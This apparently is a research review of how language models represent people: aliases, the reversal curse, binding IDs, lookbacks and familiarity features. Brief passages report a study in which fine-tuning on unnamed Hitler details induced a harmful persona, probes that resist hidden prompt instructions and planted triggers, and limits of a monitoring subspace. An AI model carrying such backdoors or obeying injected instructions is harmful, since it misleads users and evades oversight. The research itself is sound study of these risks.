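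| Wrong under the other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Pythia lost about 40 percent of its correct answers when the main name was replaced with a redirect, an alternative name for the same entity. Some of these losses are reasonable, because redirects can include bare surnames, and it is unclear which Jordan a question about "Jordan" refers to.

Nishida and colleagues also looked at how often each name occurs in the training text. If a model kept separate facts for each name, its accuracy on "Jack Back" should depend on how often it had read "Jack Back", and mentions of "David Guetta" shouldn't help. If it kept one record that every name reached equally well, only the total number of mentions should matter. The researchers counted both for ten models with public training text, using a program that links mentions to Wikipedia articles. They then correlated each count (on a log scale) with accuracy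 while holding the other count fixed. These are the results for two of the models:

| | Total mentions of the entity | Mentions under this name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, main names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other names | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, main names | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other names | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For alternative names such as "Jack Back", accuracy is predicted by both the person's total mentions and the frequency of the name itself. The link with total mentions is hard to explain if facts are stored separately for each name, but a record that doesn't depend on names can't explain why the name's frequency matters too, or why so many answers change with the name.

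The correlations are small, and bigger models don't obviously depend less on the name. In the OLMo 2 family, the figure for total mentions fell from 0.125 to 0.065 between the 1-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models when the question used an alternative name. The figure for the name's own frequency rose from 0.084 to 0.114. (The OLMo 2 counts come from a sample of a tenth of the training documents.)

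These results fit at least two explanations. The model could have one record for Guetta and retrieve it less reliably from his rarer names. Or it could store facts separately under each name, with the same facts appearing under both because articles about Guetta often give both names. To distinguish between these, a researcher could train a model on a fact about an invented woman under one name, teach it separately that she has a second name, and then ask for the fact under the second name.

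Asking a model directly whether two names refer to the same thing doesn't help much. On questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", Pythia-12B accepted 33 percent of the true pairs and rejected 71 percent of the false ones, barely better than chance overall. Gopal and colleagues got similarly poor answers from Qwen, mostly because it tended to answer "no" whether or not the names matched.

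### From a description back to a name

A description can also identify a person, and models have a well-known weakness with this kind of identification. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities, and always after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

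When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50 percent of the names and the right name for 96.7 percent of the descriptions. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0.0 and 0.1 percent. When asked who directed the film, it gave Daphne Barrington's name no higher a probability than a random name from the training data. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-7b failed in the same way. Models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure isn't a general inability to reason about identity.

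Training a finished model on a few dozen invented facts is artificial, so Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. They then asked it to name the child in each of the 1,573 parent-child pairs this produced, given the parent. GPT-4 got only 33 percent right, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough to count. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

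The usual comparison of 79 with 33 percent understates the gap. The 33 percent figure covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming the parent in those pairs is 100 percent. But OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which would lower the 33 percent figure. The Llama-1 base models had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

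The result is only weak evidence against the idea that a model represents Tom Cruise as an individual. Someone could have a mental file on Cruise that includes "his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" without having a file on her. Similarly, each card in an index sorted by surname describes one person, even though the index is useless for finding out whose mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But GPT-4 hardly seems to represent Pfeiffer herself as a person at all, because it had her name and a fact about her and couldn't get from one to the other.

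A model should not infer a name from every description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence is valid only if the relation has a proper inverse. Learning that "Tom Cruise is an actor" gives a model no reason to answer "Tom Cruise" when someone asks for an actor.

### Why models fail to reverse facts

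Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training changes the weights. When a model is trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", her name becomes more likely after his. This may add information about her to the hidden state at his name, but the update doesn't push the model to add information about him to the hidden state at her name.

Several later findings fit this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on facts in both orders became almost equally accurate in both directions, and the failures came from word order rather than from misunderstanding inverse relations. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu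 and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that training on the whole internet doesn't solve the problem because most facts occur rarely, so many hardly ever appear in the less common order. Their remedy was to train on reversed text as well, while keeping names intact.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a cause that bears more directly on individuals. They conjecture that models represent the same concept inconsistently and mix up the representations of different concepts. If a model used one representation of Pfeiffer when reading her name and an unrelated one when producing it, a fact it learned while producing her name wouldn't help when it read her name. They built a model with a different design that could reverse facts without specially arranged training data. This supports the conjecture but doesn't show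 that it explains why ordinary models fail.

A model that answers in both directions may still lack a single representation of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. This training raised reversal accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to 45 percent in a version of Gemma-3 4B, and BERT, an older kind of model, reached 86.4 percent. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell back to zero, so the models needed training on predicting that name.

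Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared hidden states for 20 facts and their reversals. The states for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent difference between them that distinguished reversals from other pairs of facts. They conclude that the models had probably stored each fact and its reversal as separate entries. But the comparison is a little unfair because it uses the states from which the models predict the missing word. That word differs between the two directions, so the states would differ even if both directions drew on one record.

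Another remedy is to add seemingly empty statements to the training data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), researchers trained a model on family relations together with identity questions such as "The name of Bob is?". Accuracy on reversed questions rose to nearly 50 percent, whereas training on the forward relations alone didn't solve the problem.

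### Reversal in recent models

The curse is much weaker in recent models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts about people, places, dates and other things. A direct question gives the item that comes first in the Wikipedia text and asks for the one that comes second, and a reverse question does the opposite. For example, if the text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

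They first checked whether each model could supply the fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. For the facts GPT-5 could supply, it correctly answered 82.9 percent of the direct questions and 74 percent of the reverse ones without reasoning first. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 33 percent, because celebrities' parents are often obscure, and other pages may well state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order.

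In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. But when the options include "Tom Cruise", a model can start from his name and check whether his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, which requires only a fact stored in the forward direction. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model generates candidates and checks each one, although Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps the model retrieve what it has stored.

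They found a similar problem with obscure subjects. When Gemini-3-Pro had the original passage, it could supply 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. The gap was wider when it had to answer questions about those facts without reasoning, at 63.3 percent for the least-visited pages and 84.6 percent for the most-visited. So a model may be able to recall a fact about a little-known person from the original wording but not from a plain question.

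### How a fact becomes attached to a name

Experiments with invented biographies show how this can happen. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and worked at Meta. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

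With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but could hardly answer questions about it. Changing the biographies made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| The same sentences, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
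| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes to predict each attribute at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. When the model had been trained on five shuffled rewordings of each biography, the probes could predict nearly all six attributes before the biography had stated any of them, when the model had read little more than the person's name.

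Their explanation is that a model with only one version of a biography can learn the wrong association. In every copy of Forger's biography, her employer follows her birth date, birth city, university and subject, so the model can learn that somebody born on October 2, 1996, who went to MIT, works at Meta, without linking Meta to her name. Once the order varies, the name is the only thing that reliably comes before the employer. Birth dates support this account, because they always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and the models answered 33 percent of questions about them correctly, far more than for the other attributes.

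Even when the wording varied, the model still attached some facts to other facts. In another version of the data, the employer always came before the city of work. The probe became much better at predicting the city once the employer had appeared, so the model had partly attached the city to the company instead of to the person.

The land surveyor from the local newspaper is like someone with a single biography in the experiment. A model might continue the article word for word and still fail to say where she works. But the experiment probably understates the chance that a model would answer correctly. When Allen-Zhu and Li included many varied biographies of some people in the training data, accuracy also rose for people who had only one. Mixing questions and answers into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the single biographies to 86.6 percent.

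The reversal curse persisted even though Berglund and colleagues used 30 wordings of each fact. Varied wording helps a model get from the name to the fact, but not from the fact to the name. Because every invented person in these experiments had exactly one name, the results can't show whether a fact is attached to the person Anya Briar Forger or to the string "Anya Briar Forger".

### Learning about people in general, then about each one

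In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to follow this learning over time. They tested an eight-layer model on wordings it hadn't seen for each person, so that reciting a memorized sentence wouldn't help. They compared its prediction error with the lowest error possible using only how common each answer is, without information about the person. This baseline is the entropy of the answers, the same quantity that Sakata and colleagues used for ambiguous names. With 100 equally common employers, it would be ln 100, or about 4.6.

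Learning had three phases. The model first learned which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common, which quickly brought its error down to the baseline. Its error then stayed there for a long time before the model began to learn which attributes belonged to which person. The length of the middle phase was almost proportional to the number of people, perhaps because a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes are specific to that person.

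During the plateau, the model gradually learned to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Before it learned this, an error in predicting Forger's employer mostly changed how the model processed irrelevant words rather than her name. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau. Attention patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, because they focused on the kind of attribute and neglected the name.

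When some people appeared much more often than others in the training text, the plateau was shorter, but the model was slower to learn about the people who appeared less often. A few famous people may therefore help a model learn how to retrieve facts about anybody, even though they take up space that could have gone to others.

As soon as the model began to recall facts about individuals, it also began to give confident, wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data, though with less confidence than for people who were. Further training on new people quickly damaged its recall of facts about the earlier ones. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a simple network without attention had the same problem, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute most of the damage to changes in the MLP blocks. A model doesn't seem to store facts about a person in weights reserved for that person.

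### A person who is never named

In the experiments so far, the name is the starting point or the answer. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues instead trained a model on 90 harmless details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, without ever naming him. None of the details identifies him on its own. The model nevertheless adopted a Hitler persona and behaved badly in ways that went well beyond the training data.

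This looks like the opposite of the reversal curse, since the model got from descriptions to a person. But a large model's training text contains a vast amount about Hitler, with the facts in every order, while Daphne Barrington's film appeared only after her name. Also, 90 details together narrow down the possibilities far more than a single detail does.

The result is good evidence that a bundle of descriptions can work as a unit. Each detail fits many people, but together the details brought out other things associated with one man, roughly as descriptivism would predict. But the result doesn't show that the model has anything beyond the bundle. If the facts were just strongly associated with each other, some of them could bring out the rest in the same way, and "Hitler" would be one more item in the set.

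A version of the harsh update test described earlier would be more informative. If 80 of the details fit Hitler and 10 fit only Mussolini, a model that only had associations between facts would probably produce a mixture of the two men instead of treating those 10 as false claims about Hitler.

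## How a model keeps people apart within one text

Suppose a user writes that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model's weights contain no information about this Alice or this Bob, so the model has to work out from the text alone which person goes with which country. If it represented the two names and two countries without linking them, it couldn't tell whether Bob lives in Paris or Bangkok. Researchers call the link between a person and their attributes binding.

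### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds the same abstract marker, a binding ID, to a person and to that person's attribute. Alice and France get marker 0, while Bob and Thailand get marker 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches his. They write the hidden states as two functions:

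state at a name = Γ<sub>E</sub>(e, k)

state at an attribute = Γ<sub>A</sub>(a, k)

Here e is the person, a is the attribute and k is the marker. The example has four such states: Γ<sub>E</sub>(Alice, 0), Γ<sub>A</sub>(France, 0), Γ<sub>E</sub>(Bob, 1) and Γ<sub>A</sub>(Thailand, 1).

If this is right, each state contains its own item and marker, and nothing else that affects the answer. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability, and they tested it by patching, mainly in LLaMA-30B. Suppose another text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". The state at "Italy" is Γ<sub>A</sub>(Italy, 0), so pasting it over the state at "France" should make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome and still answer that Bob lives in Bangkok. The answers changed as predicted. When the researchers also replaced the name, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person, and its answers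 about the original person were close to random.

The hypothesis also predicts position independence, meaning that the model should match markers regardless of where the words appear. LLaMA models add position information inside the attention computation, not to the hidden state, so Feng and Steinhardt could make a state appear to come from elsewhere in the text. They shifted the apparent positions of the two names until the names had swapped places, and the answers barely changed. Shifting the countries had a small effect, but it favored whichever country appeared later, regardless of whom the question was about.

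They then changed the markers directly. They assumed that a marker is a list of numbers that the model simply adds to the rest of the state:

Γ<sub>A</sub>(a, k) = f<sub>A</sub>(a) + b<sub>A</sub>(k)

If so, taking the average state at the second country over 500 texts and subtracting the average at the first cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between the two markers. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the markers, so that the model answers as if Alice lived in Bangkok. The table shows how often the answers still matched the original text.

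| Markers swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model choosing between the two cities at random would have scored about 0.5. Scores near zero mean the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of markers restored the original pairs, and random changes of the same size had no effect. This is unusually clean causal evidence. Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

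Models don't always use this mechanism. In a multiple-choice task, the chat model Tulu-13B stored each option together with its letter in a single state, without a shared marker. The markers also aren't specific to people. In texts about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the usual markers with ones measured on sentences about colored shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for markers from the original task and 0.31 for random ones.

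### First, second, third

A marker that works for both people and shapes can't encode much about who somebody is. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that it largely encodes order. They gave Llama 2-7B texts that list the contents of seven boxes (for example, coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M) and collected the hidden states at the box named in the question. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, they found a direction in the middle layers that tracked the box's position in the list.

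Moving the state for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about what the box contained. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", the second item in the list, and two steps changed it to "map", the third. The third step gave "map" again instead of "coat", but the remaining three steps gave the right items in order. Dai and colleagues saw the same tendency with people, in sentences like "The bean is sold by Person Alex".

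This result is consistent with position independence because Feng and Steinhardt changed where the states appeared to be after the model had computed the markers. A marker can record that Bob came second and still work when his name seems to be somewhere else.

Real people have more than one attribute, so a model needs to distinguish Bob's birthplace from his current home as well as from Alice's birthplace. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person. In one of them, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the states at the four cities form something like a grid:

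| | First kind of fact (birthplace) | Second kind of fact (home) |
|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

One direction in the hidden states separates the grid's rows, and another separates its columns. When the researchers shifted the hidden state at "Berlin" across the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" as Jose's home was highest inside Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Disturbing the states along the grid's directions damaged the model's answers, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

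The columns also depend on meaning. When a text described the jobs a man had and then the jobs he hated, the two kinds of job formed separate groups. The grid mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of facts about the later people, so it doesn't just reflect word order. But the texts were synthetic, and in a collection of real documents, the signal appeared only in passages that resembled the training examples.

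### Reading out who does what

If markers are readable, a researcher should be able to decode a whole description of the people in a text. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) did this for a limited set of attributes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." they aimed to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Their probes first identify the names and occupations at individual tokens. They then pair the names and occupations whose states match within a "binding subspace", the part of the hidden state where "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist".

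The researchers trained the probes only on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They remained accurate in three situations where the model's answers contradicted the text: when hidden instructions in the prompt misled it, when it had been through training that planted a trigger for bad answers, and when it followed gender stereotypes. A model can therefore bind a nurse's job to Greg and still answer as if Laura were the nurse. (This matters for false claims that come from misreading a supplied document.)

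Dai and colleagues also tested the cell method on texts involving stereotypes. In one text, the CEO lives in Canada and the person living in Canada is female. They used the method to identify whom "female" described, and were right 94 percent of the time when the correct answer went against the stereotype and 95 percent when it agreed.

Binding that is readable in one part of the hidden state may not be readable in another. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) examined a small subspace that is supposed to summarize what a model could put into words, and found no representation there of who does what to whom. A model's plan to deceive a user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive a model, so a monitor that reads only this subspace would respond similarly to both. The subspace did affect binding in some models, but the direction the researchers fitted for roles didn't control it.

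### Looking back for the answer

Markers are useful only if the model can get from the question to the right one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama 3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and a question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues describe the process like this:

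1. The model assigns an order marker to each person, container and drink. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second of their kind.
2. At "coffee", it gathers the markers of Carla and the cup and keeps them next to the coffee's own marker.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their markers reach the last token. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and brings back the coffee's marker, which amounts to "second drink".
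4. A further round of attention uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee".

Each round of retrieval is called a lookback. The copy at the last token is the pointer, the matching copy at the earlier token is the address, and the retrieved information is the payload.

In their best test of this account, the researchers wrote another story with different drinks and the characters in reverse order, so that the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the model's state at the last token of this story into its run on the original story. If the state already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the marker for "first drink", as the account predicts, the model should output "beer", which is wrong for both questions. States from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and states from after layer 56 produced "tea". The results come from 80 story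 pairs, chosen because the model answered them correctly.

The same mechanism can combine information about two people. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another marker for that relation and uses it to retrieve information about Carla when answering questions about Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues think that this information is Carla's order marker, but they can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

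Lookbacks would also let a model work without keeping a running summary of everybody in the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1-70B on descriptions of seven boxes whose contents changed. Probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the hidden state at the last token. The information seems to stay spread across the text until a question requires part of it. If the same is true of people, the model may not hold a full list of characters in any single place.

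### Twenty people instead of two

Order works well as a marker when there are only two or three people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models also retrieve people and their attributes in two other ways. Their example uses two short texts about what four people love, each followed by a question:

| Position | Original text | Alternative text |
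|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the alternative text, took the hidden state at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the run on the original. What the model then answers shows what the state contained:

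| Mechanism | What the patched state contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second person in the list" | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| (No effect) | Nothing the model uses | Tea |

The lexical mechanism finds the name in the question and retrieves what goes with it. Given the text "Tim loves tea", this doesn't work for the question "Who loves tea?", because attention can't draw on later words and so the model's state at "Tim" contains nothing about tea. The reflexive mechanism can answer this question because it uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

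A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie". To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's food in the alternative text to cod. Patching the state no longer produced the alternative text's answer, as we would expect if the state held a pointer, because "cod" doesn't appear in the original text. Patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, did produce "cod".

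With 20 groups in the list, position almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's behavior. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, so the model seemed to track position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for much of this imprecision. The lexical mechanism mattered most for questions about the last item in a group, and the reflexive one for questions about the first. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

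Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

score<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>pos</sub> × N(i; i<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + w<sub>lex</sub> × [i = i<sub>L</sub>] + w<sub>ref</sub> × [i = i<sub>R</sub>]

Here i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve that spreads the positional signal over neighboring groups, and it is wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favor a single group. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behavior.

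For Gemma 2-2B on one task, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's output probabilities, where 1 is perfect. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The earlier experiments with two or three people were therefore accurate about short texts but misleading about long ones.

As the researchers added filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became even less precise for people early in the text. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long documents. In a document about many people, this would also make a model most likely to confuse someone with the people mentioned just before or after them.

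### Two people on one token

So far, each token has carried information about one person. But Bogdan and Lindsey found that Alice's trait can be read from the tokens describing Bob, which raises the question of why the model doesn't confuse the two. An ordinary probe can't answer this because it detects a trait in only one form. Bogdan and Lindsey built a probe with four classifiers and, for each character, a "router" that sets how much weight each classifier gets at a given token. They trained all the parts together, without specifying what each classifier should specialize in.

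With a single classifier, the probe identified the right one of 15 traits 30 percent of the time, averaged over all characters and positions. Using two classifiers raised this to 47 percent, and using four raised it to 56 percent. One classifier specialized in the current character and another in the previous one. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so "the current character is tall" and "the previous character was tall" are largely separate patterns, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. The model can therefore represent Alice as tall at a token in Bob's description without also representing Bob as tall.

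The model uses the previous-character slot to compare adjacent characters, though the patching results showed that it doesn't use the slot to look up a single character's trait. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the researchers steered the state at "cool" as if the previous character had been uncool, and the model became more likely to report that two adjacent characters had opposite traits.

The probe found self-descriptions by the user and the assistant in the same slots as descriptions of invented characters. The models tested showed no sign of a special representation for the user or the assistant.

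Some sentences seem to require two complete bindings on one token. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then asked who prepared or consumed each item. At "food", the model has to keep "Alice prepares" separate from "Bob consumes". A model that got only one of these bindings right and guessed the other would score 75 percent.

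Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, and much larger open models also made frequent mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the vocabulary wasn't the problem. Two frontier models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly got the single-sentence version right. Bogdan and Lindsey couldn't examine the internal states of these closed models, which might bind both people at "food" or move one binding to the next token. The test required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons first can rewrite the sentence as two simpler ones.

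### Pronouns and groups

Texts usually refer to people by pronoun as well as by name, so a model also has to connect each pronoun with the right person. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied how small models do this and how they treat two people as a group. They compared sentence openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" can come next, with "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at", where "her" is the natural choice.

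Researchers found three sets of attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B that affect which pronoun the model produces. One head, in layer 13, links pronouns to earlier mentions, such as "he" to "John". Heads in the middle and later layers, the most important of them in layer 17, attend to a whole phrase such as "Mary and her sister" if it describes a suitable group. Two heads in layer 23 then attend to the people the pronoun will refer to and influence the model's choice of pronoun. Two smaller models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium, gave similar results.

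The layer 13 head connects different expressions for the same person within one text, which is roughly what the alias test requires. The evidence for groups is weaker. People are more likely to wave at a sister than at a bike, and some of the heads may respond to that difference without representing Mary and her sister as a group. Dang and colleagues also say they aren't sure the circuit is used only to work out what pronouns refer to.

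### A second Michael Jordan

Binding lets a model represent individuals in a limited way. Within one text, the model can distinguish Alice from Bob, and swapping their markers changes its answers about both. But the second character in the next text will get much the same marker as Bob, and so will the second shape in a list of shapes. The marker stands for a role that any character or object can fill, and it is linked to Bob only while the text is in the prompt. In terms of mental files, the marker could be the label that keeps Bob's file separate from Alice's, but the model reuses the same few labels for each new set of files.

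The lexical mechanism can't separate people who share a name. One of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments comes close to testing whether a model can still tell them apart. They used sentences that link a name, a country and a hobby, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Carol from Japan likes hunting". When both sentences used the same name, the model still gave the right hobby for each country every time, and swapping the markers reversed its answers. But the question mentioned the country, so the model could have linked Italy with arts and Japan with hunting without representing two Carols.

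When a character shares a famous person's name, the model may also retrieve stored facts about the famous person. Suppose a story is about a plumber in Leeds called Michael Jordan. Google DeepMind's athlete study suggests that a model starts retrieving facts about the basketball player from the name alone. If the model simply adds a marker to its internal state at the name, as Feng and Steinhardt's formula implies, the marker would distinguish the plumber from the other characters but wouldn't remove the basketball facts. Words like "plumber" before the name might suppress them.

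None of these binding experiments used a famous person's name, so they can't show which effect is stronger. To test this directly, a researcher could put both men in one text, with the plumber living in Leeds and the former Bulls guard in Florida, and ask the model where the Michael Jordan who lives in Leeds was born. The researcher would then swap the markers on "Leeds" and "Florida". If "Brooklyn" became a much more likely answer, the markers would be helping to determine whose stored facts the model retrieves. If its probability didn't change, the stored facts would be attached to the name, whichever man the question was about.

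An experiment with countries provides evidence that markers can direct the retrieval of stored facts. After Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers, the model placed Alice in Bangkok, although the text mentioned only Thailand. The marker determined which country went with Alice, and the model's weights supplied the capital. But France and Thailand have different names, so the experiment did not test whether markers can select between two sets of facts stored under the same name.

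## How a model registers that a name is familiar

A model can recognize "Michael Jordan" as a name it has facts about without working out which Michael Jordan a text means. A test can easily fail to distinguish recognizing the name from identifying the person.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 models for knowledge of 4,685 people and other entities beyond familiarity with their names. Each question included the person's role, employer and field, to distinguish one Wei Zhang from another. A separate model graded the answers, giving credit only for a specific, true fact about that exact person that couldn't be guessed from the question. A biography of the wrong Wei Zhang scored zero. On average, 40 percent of the models recognized a working researcher and 12 percent recognized a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. For invented people,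 the figure was at most 2 percent.

A score of zero on this test could mean that the name was new to the model, or that the model registered the name as familiar but described someone else. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which happened.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal familiarity signal in Google's open model Gemma 2. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the base model for several facts about each, such as a player's birthplace and teams. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. They acknowledge that some labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to retrieve one it has.

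They then used sparse autoencoders to find out which features were active at the last token of each name, and scored every feature:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Suppose a feature is active for 90 percent of known players and 10 percent of unknown ones. Its separation for players is 0.8. If it scores 0.7 for cities, 0.6 for films and 0.3 for songs, its overall score is 0.3, because they used the lowest of the four. The feature with the highest overall score became the "known entity" feature, and the same calculation in reverse gave an "unknown entity" feature. The most general features were in the middle layers. These are some of the names that activated each one in Gemma 2 2B:

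| Known-entity feature | Unknown-entity feature |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between these features' activity and token probabilities across a large body of web text. This suggests that the features don't only register how predictable a token is, as "Jordan" is after "Michael". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53 percent of the titles and the known-entity feature for 6 percent. The separation was less clean in Gemma 2 9B, at 55 and 22 percent.

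### Making a known player unknown

To see whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer write to that feature's direction, it declined far less often than usual. Strengthening the feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown.

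The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have linked refusal to a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that the base model already represented.

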